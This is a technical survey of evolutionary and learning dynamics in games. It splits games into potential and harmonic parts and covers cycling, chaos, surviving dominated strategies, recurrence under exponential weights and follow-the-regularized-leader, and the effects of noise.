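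Hwang and Rey-Bellet suggest that a game with a small non-potential part should behave much like a potential game, and that one with a large non-potential part should cycle. The second suggestion needs qualifying, because a population can circle the centre and still converge to it. This happens with w = 11 and l = 10, where the non-potential part has 21 times the weight of the potential part. Near the centre, the deviation shrinks at the rate (w − l)/6 and rotates at the rate (w + l)/(2√3). With w = 2 and l = 1, each circuit takes 7.3 units of time and reduces the deviation to 30 per cent of its size. With w = 11 and l = 10, a circuit takes 1.04 units and leaves 84 per cent, but the size of the deviation after any given time is the same in both cases. The non-potential part affects only the speed of rotation and neither attracts nor repels, so even a tiny potential part decides the long-run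 outcome.

### Every failure is a sum of two well-behaved games

Any symmetric two-player game with matrix A is the sum of a common-interest game, ½(A + A'), and a symmetric zero-sum game, ½(A − A'). Under the best response, BNN, Smith and replicator dynamics, populations settle down in the common-interest game, and in the zero-sum game their state or its time average converges to equilibrium. Any such game in which a population cycles for ever or behaves chaotically is therefore the sum of two games in which behaviour is orderly, so a dynamic's convergence in both parts does not imply that it converges in the full game.

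The same limit applies to games with separate roles. Legacci and colleagues cite Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's proof that no learning rule converges to equilibrium in every game if each player adjusts without considering the other players' payoffs.

The simplest example is bad Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 1 and l = 2. Under the best response dynamic, a population playing only the potential part would usually end up all on one strategy, and a population playing only the zero-sum part would spiral in to the centre. A population playing the whole game does neither. While Paper is the best reply, the state moves toward the Paper corner, where Paper earns 0, so Paper's payoff π changes at the rate 0 − π. The same holds for Rock and Scissors, so the highest payoff converges to 0. At the centre all three strategies earn −1/3, so a population that starts anywhere else ends up circling the triangle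 on which the best strategy earns 0.

The corners of this triangle are (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) and (4/7, 1/7, 2/7), and each side takes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of time. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, called such cycles Shapley polygons, after Shapley's 1964 example. They had already linked these cycles to the time averages of the replicator dynamic in the games they studied.

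Under the replicator dynamic, when nearly everyone plays Rock, the share of Paper grows at the rate w = 1, because the circulating part contributes 1.5 and the potential part −0.5. Every corner therefore repels the population along one edge, and solutions approach a cycle along the three edges of the simplex. Sandholm shows that solutions of the BNN, Smith and logit dynamics instead approach closed orbits inside the simplex, at a different position for each dynamic.

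How much a small potential part matters also depends on the dynamic. With w = 10 and l = 11, the best response dynamic approaches a small triangle on which every share is between 30 and 37 per cent. An average agent there could gain at most 1/3 by switching to the best strategy. The replicator dynamic still ends up near the edges, and whenever nearly everyone plays the same strategy, agents could gain almost 10 by switching.

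### Chaos from a climb and a circulation

With four strategies, the dynamics of the sum can be chaotic. Sandholm gives an example from Alain Arneodo and colleagues (1980) and Brian Skyrms (1992), with payoff rows (0, −12, 0, 22), (20, 0, 0, −10), (−21, −4, 0, 35) and (10, −2, 2, 0). The only equilibrium that uses every strategy is the even split. Starting from (0.24, 0.26, 0.25, 0.25), the replicator dynamic spirals around it. After the share of strategy 3 has fallen close to zero, it sometimes rises above 0.6 on the next circuit and sometimes stays below 0.4. Approximate knowledge of past behaviour is not enough to predict which will happen, because nearby solutions move apart exponentially.

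Splitting this matrix gives no hint of trouble. All four rows have the same mean, so there is no drift term, and after subtracting column constants only S and N remain:

| Part | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-interest | (−2.25, 5.125, −11.875, 9) | (5.125, 4.5, 0, −9.625) | (−11.875, 0, −0.5, 12.375) | (9, −9.625, 12.375, −11.75) |
| Anti-potential | (0, −12.625, 11.375, 1.25) | (12.625, 0, −0.5, −12.125) | (−11.375, 0.5, 0, 10.875) | (−1.25, 12.125, −10.875, 0) |

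The common-interest and anti-potential parts are almost equal in size, with squared entries adding up to 1,151.75 and 1,111.75, and chaos appears only when they are combined. Under the common-interest part alone, almost every population settles on one of three mixtures of two strategies. Under the anti-potential part alone, every population that starts with all strategies in use either rests or repeats a closed orbit. N maps a second vector v to zero, besides the vector of ones, so the weighted sum Σ vᵢ ln xᵢ stays constant as well as the product of the shares. Together these two constants confine the population to a curve in the three-dimensional state space.

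### Zeeman games

A sum of games can also have equilibria and stability that neither part has. Zeeman games, named after the mathematician Christopher Zeeman, have both an attracting state that uses every strategy and an evolutionarily stable pure strategy. Hwang and Rey-Bellet construct them by adding η times a Rock-Paper-Scissors game, in which strategy 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, to a common-interest game with eigenvalues 2α and 2β.

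With α = 1, β = −2 and η = 1.8, the payoffs are as follows, multiplied by 15 to remove fractions.

| Game | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-interest part | (5, 20, −25) | (20, −40, 20) | (−25, 20, 5) |
| Anti-potential part | (0, 27, −27) | (−27, 0, 27) | (27, −27, 0) |
| Sum | (5, 47, −52) | (−7, −40, 47) | (2, −7, 5) |

The best reply to strategy 1 is strategy 2 in the common-interest part and strategy 3 in the anti-potential part. In the sum of the two parts, the best reply is strategy 1 itself, which earns 5 against strategy 1 while the other strategies earn −7 and 2. Strategy 1 is a strict equilibrium of the whole game but not of either part.

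Adding circulation also changes the stability of the centre. In the common-interest part the centre is a saddle, where deviations in the direction (1, 0, −1), which move agents from strategy 3 to strategy 1, grow at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue 2, and deviations in the direction (1, −2, 1) shrink at a rate proportional to 4. Circulation rotates every deviation through both directions. If the rotation is fast enough, deviations shrink overall, because the average of 2 and −4 is −1. The eigenvalues of the whole game are −1 ± 0.85i, so the population spirals in to the centre under the replicator dynamic.

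The strength of the circulation, η, has to lie between 1.63 and 2, because below 1.63 the centre is still a saddle, and at 2 or more strategy 1 is no longer a strict equilibrium. Hwang and Rey-Bellet also give a four-strategy example, with eigenvalues −2.5, −2.5 and 2 and a circulating weight of 1.9.

This stability depends on the replicator dynamic as well as on the game. Arbitrarily close to the centre, there are states at which strategy 1 is the best reply. Under the best response dynamic, a population at such a state moves toward the corner where everyone plays strategy 1. It never turns back, because strategy 1's payoff lead grows as more agents adopt it. The replicator dynamic returns the same population to the centre if it starts close enough. Zusai's theorem on common stability does not apply, because z'Az is positive for z = (1, 0, −1) and negative for z = (1, −2, 1).

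### Dominated strategies that survive

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the population does. In terms of the parts, the simplest case is a copy of another strategy that always earns d less than the original. This disadvantage lies entirely in the drift term. Under the replicator dynamic, the logarithm of the ratio of the original's share to the copy's then grows at the constant rate d, whatever the common-interest and anti-potential parts do. With d = 0.1, the ratio grows by a factor of about 22,000 in 100 units of time, so the copy dies out.

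*Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) shows that this elimination is an exception. Hofbauer and Sandholm begin with bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, under a large family of dynamics that includes BNN and Smith, and add a fourth strategy, Twin, with the same payoffs as Scissors. Agents join the two strategies at equal rates and leave each in proportion to its share, so the shares become equal. The population cycles around the equilibria, where Scissors and Twin together have a third of the population. At some point in every circuit their combined share exceeds a third, so Twin's share exceeds a sixth. By a continuity argument, the cycle persists if Twin's payoff falls by a small d, even though Scissors then strictly dominates Twin.

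The reduction d need not be tiny. In numerical results that Sandholm reports for the Smith dynamic with w = 1 and l = 2, the share of the population playing Twin keeps returning to at least 10 per cent if d is at most 0.31, at least 5 per cent if d is at most 0.47, and at least 1 per cent if d is at most 0.66.

The general theorem covers every dynamic with four properties: the motion varies continuously with payoffs and the state, positive correlation and Nash stationarity hold, and an unused strategy that is a best reply gains users whenever the state is not an equilibrium. For each such dynamic there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. The replicator and best response dynamics lack some of these properties. A rule under which agents usually imitate others and very occasionally try a strategy directly has all four, although its motion is almost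 the same as the replicator dynamic's.

The proof uses a game with non-linear payoffs, which Hofbauer and Sandholm call the hypnodisk. Inside a small circle around the centre of the simplex, its payoffs are those of a coordination game, which push the state outwards. Outside a larger circle, they are the negatives of those payoffs, which push the state inwards. Between the circles, the payoff vectors turn gradually through 180 degrees, so there is no equilibrium there. Both the inner and the outer payoffs come from a potential, but under any dynamic with positive correlation and Nash stationarity, the state moves out of the inner circle or in from beyond the outer one, and ends up cycling between the two.

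A dominated strategy can survive only if payoffs keep changing, because under Nash stationarity a solution that converges must converge to an equilibrium, where nobody uses a dominated strategy. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that agents who notice that a strategy is dominated will avoid it. But they doubt that agents in large games can make the necessary comparisons, since these involve payoffs at states other than the current one.

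Dominated strategies can survive even when agents do not try unused strategies. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) attribute their survival to an advantage for rare strategies, which standard imitation does not give. They describe reasonable imitation rules that favour rare or frequent strategies and also let dominated strategies survive.

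### Games close to a potential game

If a game has a small anti-potential part, its dynamics should resemble those of a potential game. In *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) prove bounds of this kind for players who adjust in discrete steps. They define the distance δ between two games as the largest difference, over all switches by a single player, between what the player gains in one game and in the other. Potential games satisfy linear equations, so convex optimization can find the one closest to a given game.

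For two players with two strategies each, δ can be computed from Monderer and Shapley's test. In one of their examples, the payoffs are (8, 2) and (8, 8) in the first row and (2, 2) and (12, 10) in the second. As the players take turns switching strategies around the four cells, the switching player gains 6, 4, −8 and 6, for a total of 8. In a potential game this total is zero. The smallest correction lowers each gain by 2, so δ = 2. The resulting potential game has payoffs (7, 3) and (9, 7) in the first row and (3, 1) and (11, 11) in the second.

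Suppose now that players move one at a time, chosen at random, and each switches to a strategy with a higher payoff. If the game has h combinations of strategies, play ends up among combinations where no player can gain more than δh by switching. This is because play that does not stop at an equilibrium keeps returning to the same combinations. Any switch with gain a must then belong to a closed path of at most h switches, none of which lowers the payoff of the player who switches. The gains along this path add up to at least a. In the potential game, the gains from the same switches add up to zero, and each gain differs by at most δ between the two games, so a ≤ δh.

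This bound can be very loose. In the example, δh is 8 and no player can gain more than 8 anywhere, so the bound excludes nothing, even though play converges to the equilibrium where both players choose their second strategy. A game with two players and ten strategies each has 100 strategy combinations, so the bound excludes something only if δ is below one per cent of the largest gain in the game.

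Candogan and colleagues also consider players who revise one at a time by the logit rule. In a potential game φ, the long-run probability of a combination p is proportional to exp(φ(p)/τ), where τ is the noise level. In a game at distance δ, each probability differs from this value by at most

(e^c − 1)/(e^c + 1), with c = 2δ(h − 1)/τ.

With four combinations and δ = 0.01, the difference is at most 3 percentage points when τ = 1 but can be as much as 29 points when τ = 0.1. As τ goes to zero, the combinations that keep a positive probability have a potential within 4δ(h − 1) of the maximum. For fictitious play, if the game has finitely many equilibria and δ is small enough, the frequencies of past choices converge to a small neighbourhood of the equilibria, which shrinks to the equilibria as δ goes to zero.

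These results depend on the nearby game having a potential, because without one a small change in payoffs can transform the dynamics. Suppose a two-player game has payoffs (0, 1) and (0, 0) in the first row and (1, 0) and (θ, 2) in the second. If θ = 0.01, players who switch one at a time to better strategies end up in the second row and second column. If θ = −0.01, they cycle through all four combinations of strategies forever. Both games are about 1 away from the closest potential game, however small θ is.

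*On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) extends some of its results for potential games to near-potential games, using the same distance measure. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) replaces the distance with its measure of potentialness and computes this numerically for generic matrix games, so it also applies to games that are far from any potential game.

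### Chaos in discrete time

For two players who learn by the exponential weights rule, the split predicts one feature of the dynamics exactly. In *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, Cheung and Tao (2020) track the volume of a small set of starting points in the space of cumulative payoffs. In continuous time, this volume stays constant in every two-player game. With a step size ε, each round multiplies it by approximately 1 + ε²C, where C depends on the game and the current mixed strategies.

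To compute C, subtract from each payoff of player 1 its row average and column average under the current mixed strategies, and add back the overall average. Do the same for player 2. Then C is minus the expected product of the two results. Now split the game into a zero-sum part (Z, −Z) and a common-interest part (K, K), and write Z̃ and K̃ for the payoffs after this subtraction. The product is (Z̃ + K̃)(−Z̃ + K̃), in which the mixed terms cancel, so

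C = E[Z̃²] − E[K̃²].

The zero-sum part always expands volume and the common-interest part always contracts it. If volume grows exponentially, so does the distance between some paths that start close together, which Cheung and Tao call Lyapunov chaos. In Matching Pennies, C = 16x(1 − x)y(1 − y). At the earlier starting point (0.8, 0.5), C is 0.64, so with a step size of 0.5 a small patch grows by 16 per cent in the first round. As play spirals outwards, C falls towards zero, so their theorems cover only play in which the probability of every strategy stays at or above some fixed minimum.

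This notion of chaos is weaker than the one in the four-strategy game, where solutions stay in a bounded region and never settle into a pattern. An ordinary outward spiral, as in Matching Pennies, also meets this weaker definition.

Cheung and Tao give an exact condition for C to be non-negative at every state. For any two rows j, j′ and two columns k, k′, let a = U¹ⱼₖ + U¹ⱼ′ₖ′ − U¹ⱼₖ′ − U¹ⱼ′ₖ, and let b be the same expression for player 2. The condition is that |a − b| ≥ |a + b| for every such square of entries, which means that a and b never have the same sign. If one player wants to match the other's choice within a square, the other wants to mismatch it or has no preference between matching and mismatching. If a and b are also non-zero in at least one square, the dynamics are chaotic in Cheung and Tao's sense for all small enough step sizes. In their three-by-three example, the common-interest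 part is a quarter of the zero-sum part, up to terms that do not affect C, so C is 1 − 1/16 = 15/16 of its value in the zero-sum part alone.

Small changes to such a game usually preserve strict inequalities, so chaotic games have positive volume in the space of all two-player games, whereas zero-sum games have volume zero. Changing the units of either player's payoffs can change the split but doesn't affect the condition. If player 2's payoffs in Matching Pennies are tripled, the game has a common-interest part, but a and b still have opposite signs.

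Even if a and b have the same sign in some squares, the zero-sum part can dominate if it is much larger. Let r(Z) and r(K) be the largest absolute entries left in Z and K after subtracting the row and column constants that make those entries as small as possible. If every strategy keeps a probability of at least 0.1, chaos follows when r(Z) is more than ten times r(K).

The learning rule determines which part causes the instability. In the optimistic version of exponential weights, players count the latest payoffs twice and subtract the previous ones, which reverses the sign of the volume change. This is consistent with the rule's convergence in zero-sum games, but *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves that the rule is chaotic in coordination games. Cheung and Tao extend this result to all two-player potential games, since a potential game differs from a common-interest game only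 by terms that do not affect C. With more players, C is the sum of one term for each pair of players and is never positive in a potential game.

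## Harmonic games: the part of a many-player game that has no potential

In a potential game with any number of players, payoff-following dynamics approach rest points. Candogan and colleagues separate a game's potential part from its harmonic part, in which the players' gains from all unilateral deviations add up to zero at every pure strategy profile. They left open how learning behaves in harmonic games, and for more than a decade mathematicians understood only special cases. In 2024, Legacci and colleagues settled the question for the replicator dynamic by showing that almost every solution keeps returning close to its starting point.

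Most earlier results on cycling concerned two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, the fact that payoffs add up to zero is little evidence of conflict. Any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player with a single strategy, as in the three-player version of Shapley's example, without changing the first two players' incentives. Adding such a player cannot make a game harmonic, because that player has no other strategy to switch to. For example, if the first two players each earn 1 for choosing the same option and 0 otherwise, each would lose 1 by switching once they coordinate, so the gains from switching sum to −2 with or without the third player.

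Unlike zero-sum games, harmonic games cannot have a strict equilibrium, where every deviation lowers the payoff of the player who makes it. The gains from deviating must add up to zero in a harmonic game, but at a strict equilibrium they would all be negative. Every harmonic game in Candogan and colleagues' sense has a fully mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses each of their strategies with equal probability.

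### Exponential weights and regret

Legacci and colleagues study a few players who learn in continuous time by exponential weights, a rule that chooses each strategy's probability using a running total of what that strategy would have earned. This is the replicator dynamic, with a player's mixed strategy in place of a population state.

Each player's regret, which is how much less the player earns than the best fixed strategy would have earned, therefore stays bounded whatever the opponents do. If a player has n strategies and starts with an equal mix of them, the regret never exceeds ln n.

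If every player's average regret vanishes, the joint frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over strategy profiles from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, each player's average strategy then approaches equilibrium, but in other games the guarantee can be weak. Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk showed that players can have negative regret at all times while playing only strictly dominated strategies, so finding out what players do requires following the path of their strategies.

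### Climbing and circulating

Hermann von Helmholtz's theorem splits a flow in ordinary space, such as the motion of a fluid, into two parts, provided the flow fades quickly enough far away. The first is the gradient of a function, and a flow along a gradient generally settles where the function is flat. The second is incompressible, meaning it moves sets of points without changing their volume, so it has no attractors. Legacci and colleagues asked whether splitting the replicator dynamic this way matches the split of the game into potential and harmonic parts.

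With ordinary distances it does not, because the replicator dynamic of a potential game need not be a gradient. Suppose two players both win 1 when their coins match and both lose 1 when they differ, and let x and y be their probabilities of showing heads. The replicator dynamic is

ẋ = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1),  ẏ = 2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

ẋ and ẏ are not the partial derivatives of a single function. If they were, the derivative of ẋ with respect to y, 4x(1 − x), would equal the derivative of ẏ with respect to x, 4y(1 − y), but the two differ at most states.

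The Shahshahani metric, which treats a given change in a strategy's frequency as larger when the strategy is rare, removes this mismatch. With two strategies per player, the steepest path up a function φ under this metric has velocity (x(1 − x)∂φ/∂x, y(1 − y)∂φ/∂y). Taking φ = (2x − 1)(2y − 1) gives the equations above. Legacci and colleagues show that under the replicator dynamic, in every game, with or without a potential, each player follows the steepest path up their own payoff under this metric.

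They call a game incompressible if the replicator dynamic preserves volume, also measured by the Shahshahani metric. The rate at which a small set of states expands, relative to its size, is the divergence. For the replicator dynamic, it equals

½ Σᵢ Σₐ (uᵢ(a) − ūᵢ),

where uᵢ(a) is what player i would earn from strategy a against the others' current mixtures, and ūᵢ is what player i earns on average. At a pure profile, the double sum is the total gain from all unilateral deviations. At a mixed state, it is the average of these totals over all pure profiles, weighted by their probabilities. If the total is zero at every pure profile, the divergence is therefore zero everywhere, and the converse holds because the pure profiles are the corners of the state space. The incompressible games are thus exactly the harmonic games.

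The calculation also shows that ordinary geometry fails only for the gradient part. The divergence of the replicator dynamic is exactly twice as large with ordinary volume, so it vanishes in the same games. But the match between harmonic and volume-preserving games depends on the dynamic. Inside the simplex, the projection dynamic preserves ordinary volume in every game, because a player's payoffs do not depend on that player's own mixture.

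### Why play returns

The sum in the divergence formula also yields a constant of motion. Under the replicator dynamic, the logarithm of the probability of strategy a grows at the rate uᵢ(a) − ūᵢ. The sum of the logarithms of all players' probabilities therefore changes at twice the divergence. In a harmonic game this rate is zero, so the product of all the probabilities stays constant. Legacci and colleagues find it surprising that volume preservation comes with a conserved quantity, since neither property generally implies the other, but here both follow because the sum in the divergence formula is zero.

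Almost every solution is recurrent by Poincaré's argument, as in two-player zero-sum games, because the dynamics preserve volume and the space has finite total volume. The Shahshahani metric turns each player's simplex into a piece of a sphere of radius 2. This piece has volume π for a player with two strategies and 2π for a player with three. A recurrent solution cannot converge unless it starts at a rest point. The result requires continuous time and exact payoffs. In two-player zero-sum games, it also requires a fully mixed equilibrium, which every harmonic game has.

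In Candogan and colleagues' example with three drivers and two roads, the harmonic part consists of three games of Matching Pennies. Let sᵢ be the probability that player i takes the first road minus the probability that player i takes the second. In this part, the first road's payoff minus the second's is −s₂ − s₃ for player 1, s₁ − s₃ for player 2 and s₁ + s₂ for player 3. If we multiply each difference by the same player's sᵢ and add the products, all the terms cancel, which is the harmonic condition for this game.

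Suppose player 1 starts by taking the first road with probability 0.8, and players 2 and 3 with probability 0.5. The product of all six probabilities stays at its initial value, 0.16 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.01. Player 1's log-odds minus player 2's plus player 3's is also constant, because the three payoff leads cancel. Together the two constants confine play to a closed curve around an equilibrium in which players 1 and 3 take the first road with probability 0.61 and player 2 with probability 0.39. This is one of a line of equilibria with s₁ = s₃ = −s₂. Each end of the line is a pure equilibrium where nobody gains or loses by switching, though most harmonic games have no pure equilibria.

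Adding a potential part to a harmonic game can end the recurrence. Legacci and colleagues simulated mixtures of a potential game and a harmonic game with three players, each with two strategies. Play was periodic in the harmonic game and converged to a pure equilibrium in the potential game. In the mixtures, the recurrence broke down as the weight on the potential game increased.

Recurrence does not imply that a game is harmonic. The original game with three drivers also has a potential part, but play in it still cycles. Player 1's choice does not affect players 2 and 3, who play Matching Pennies against each other, and their strategies follow a closed curve. Player 1's log-odds change at the rate −2s₂ − 2s₃, while those of players 2 and 3 change at the rates −s₃ and s₂. Player 1's log-odds therefore equal a constant plus twice the difference between the log-odds of players 2 and 3, so when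 players 2 and 3 return to their starting points, player 1 does too.

### Weighted harmonic games

In Candogan and colleagues' definition, whether a game is harmonic depends on the units of each player's payoffs and on whether a strategy is listed twice. *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition, adapted from Joseph Abdou and three co-authors. Under this definition, a game is harmonic if every strategy can be given a positive weight so that the weighted gains from all unilateral deviations add up to zero at every pure profile. Each gain is multiplied by the weight of the strategy the player switches to.

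Matching Pennies with player 2's stakes tripled is harmonic in this sense, with weights of 3 on player 1's strategies and 1 on player 2's. When the coins match, player 1 would lose 2 by switching and player 2 would gain 6, and 3 × (−2) + 6 = 0. If tails appears twice among player 2's strategies, giving each copy half the weight restores the balance. Abdou and colleagues proved that for any choice of weights, every game splits into a potential game and a game that is harmonic with those weights. They also proved that the split, which depends on the weights, is unique up to nonstrategic terms.

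One can also write the condition for mixed strategies. Let mᵢ be the total weight of player i's strategies, and let qᵢ be the mixed strategy whose probabilities are proportional to the weights. A game is harmonic with these weights if and only if

Σᵢ mᵢ(xᵢ − qᵢ)'Fᵢ(x) = 0 for every state x,

where Fᵢ(x) is player i's payoff vector. Once each player's payoffs are multiplied by mᵢ, the combined payoff vector is thus always at a right angle to the direction from q. The state q, which *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* calls the strategic centre, is always an equilibrium.

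Every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium is harmonic, because that equilibrium is a strategic centre. With more players, harmonic games need not resemble null stable games, because the equation compares each state only with q, not with every other state. The set of equilibria of a null stable game is always convex, but *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* includes a three-player harmonic game whose equilibrium set is not convex.

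The paper's example of a weighted game is a siege. An army chooses whether to attack a fortress, and the fortress chooses whether to prepare its defences. Attacking earns the army −3 if the fortress is defended and 2 if it is not, while staying away earns 0. The fortress earns 1 if it defends against an attack, −1 if it defends for nothing, −4 if an attack finds it undefended and 0 otherwise. Let a be the probability of an attack and d the probability of a defence. Attacking beats staying away by 2 − 5d, and defending beats not defending by 6a − 1. The centre is a = 1/6 and d = 2/5, with total weights of 6 for the army and 5 for the fortress. The equation holds because

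6(a − 1/6)(2 − 5d) + 5(d − 2/5)(6a − 1) = 0.

Under the replicator dynamic, the product of the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, stays constant over time. Here that product is a(1 − a)⁵d²(1 − d)³.

### Follow the regularized leader

Exponential weights belong to a family of rules known as follow the regularized leader. At each time t, player i chooses the mixed strategy p that maximizes

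p'yᵢ(t) − hᵢ(p),

where yᵢ(t) is the vector of total past payoffs to the player's strategies. The regularizer hᵢ is a strongly convex function, usually one that makes concentrated play costly. It has the same role as the cost function in Hofbauer and Sandholm's model of noisy choice, but here the player applies the formula to total past payoffs. If hᵢ is negative entropy, the rule is exponential weights. If it is half the sum of squared probabilities, the players follow the projection dynamic while all their strategies are in use. In continuous time, regret never exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest values of hᵢ.

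Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski had conjectured that all these rules are recurrent in harmonic games. They could not extend their own proof, because the match between incompressible and harmonic games holds only for the replicator dynamic. The proof in *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* tracks the differences between the total payoffs of a player's strategies instead of working on the simplex. In the space of these differences, every rule in the family preserves volume in every game, as the replicator dynamic does in log-odds coordinates.

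These differences stay bounded because a weighted sum over the players is constant. Player i's term is mᵢ times the amount by which the expression that the player maximizes is larger at the current strategy than at qᵢ. The sum changes at the rate Σᵢ mᵢ(xᵢ − qᵢ)'Fᵢ(x), which is zero in a harmonic game. Since qᵢ puts positive probability on every strategy, a constant sum keeps all the payoff differences bounded, and Poincaré's theorem then gives recurrence. The result holds for every harmonic game with any weights, but again only in continuous time and with exact payoffs.

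### Looking one step ahead

In discrete time, the basic version of these rules moves play away from equilibrium instead of cycling around it. Suppose both players in Matching Pennies use step size η and the regularizer ½x², where x is the probability of heads. Until play reaches the boundary, every round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, an even split between heads and tails, by 1 + 16η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 7.7 per cent a round. Players who start 0.1 away from equilibrium are 0.44 away after 20 rounds, and they eventually cycle between best responses.

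Adding an extrapolation step reverses this. The players first make a trial move using the payoffs at the current state, then make the real move from the original state using the payoffs at the trial state. In a game where payoffs circulate, the payoffs at the trial state point slightly inwards, which offsets the outward drift of a straight step. In the example, this multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 − 16η² + 256η⁴ per round. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by 7 per cent a round and is 0.024 after 20 rounds.

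The procedure requires players to observe payoffs twice per round. The optimistic version requires only one observation, because it makes the new trial move using the payoffs from the previous trial state. It is even faster in the same example, where the distance eventually shrinks by about 11 per cent a round.

Legacci and colleagues prove that play under any rule of this kind with a smooth enough regularizer converges to the set of Nash equilibria in every harmonic game. They also prove that each player's total regret stays below a bound that does not depend on the number of rounds. The best bounds known for general games when the paper appeared grew with a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The convergence is more surprising than in two-player zero-sum games, where the equilibria form a convex set that the standard proofs rely on.

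The convergence result requires a step size below a limit that depends on the number of players, the game's weights and how steeply payoffs change, so someone must know these in advance. Players must also observe exactly what each strategy would earn against the others' mixed strategies, though in practice they would more often see only the result of the actions taken. The paper leaves open whether convergence still holds with such limited information. It also proves no rate of convergence to equilibrium, but conjectures that the distance shrinks geometrically.

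### Noisy payoffs

*The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) keeps continuous time but drops the assumption of exact payoffs. Random shocks, modelled as Brownian motion, disturb each player's running totals. The shocks can be correlated, for instance because two routes share a congested road, and their size can depend on the state, but they must never vanish in any direction. The regularizer must become infinitely steep at the boundary of the simplex, which allows entropy but rules out the quadratic regularizer.

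In a harmonic game, the quantity that measures distance from the strategic centre is constant without noise but grows without limit on average when noise is added. It is a convex function of the running totals, so a shock in one direction raises it by more than an equal shock in the opposite direction lowers it.

In Matching Pennies under exponential weights, suppose the shocks give each player's log-odds a variance of 0.1 per unit of time. The negative logarithm of x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which was constant without noise, then rises at an average rate of 0.1 × [x(1 − x) + y(1 − y)]. This rate is 0.05 when both players mix evenly and about 0.002 when both show heads with probability 0.99. The outward push weakens near the corners but stays positive as long as both players mix.

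Cauvin and colleagues prove that play takes finite expected time to leave any region that stays away from the boundary, and infinite expected time to return. Individual paths may still return, so play need not converge to the boundary, and no smaller set of strategies attracts it for good. In any game with such noise, each player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, and play can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium. Most harmonic games have no pure equilibrium, so play in them does not converge.

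In stochastic fictitious play, random shocks had the opposite effect and made play converge in two-player zero-sum games. Each shock in that model affects one choice, whose weight in the record of past play declines over time, whereas under exponential weights with noise every shock stays in the running total permanently. How noise enters matters even among versions of the replicator dynamic. If the shocks instead affect reproduction rates, or the payoffs that imitators compare, solutions in zero-sum games typically do converge to the boundary, even when the noise is small.
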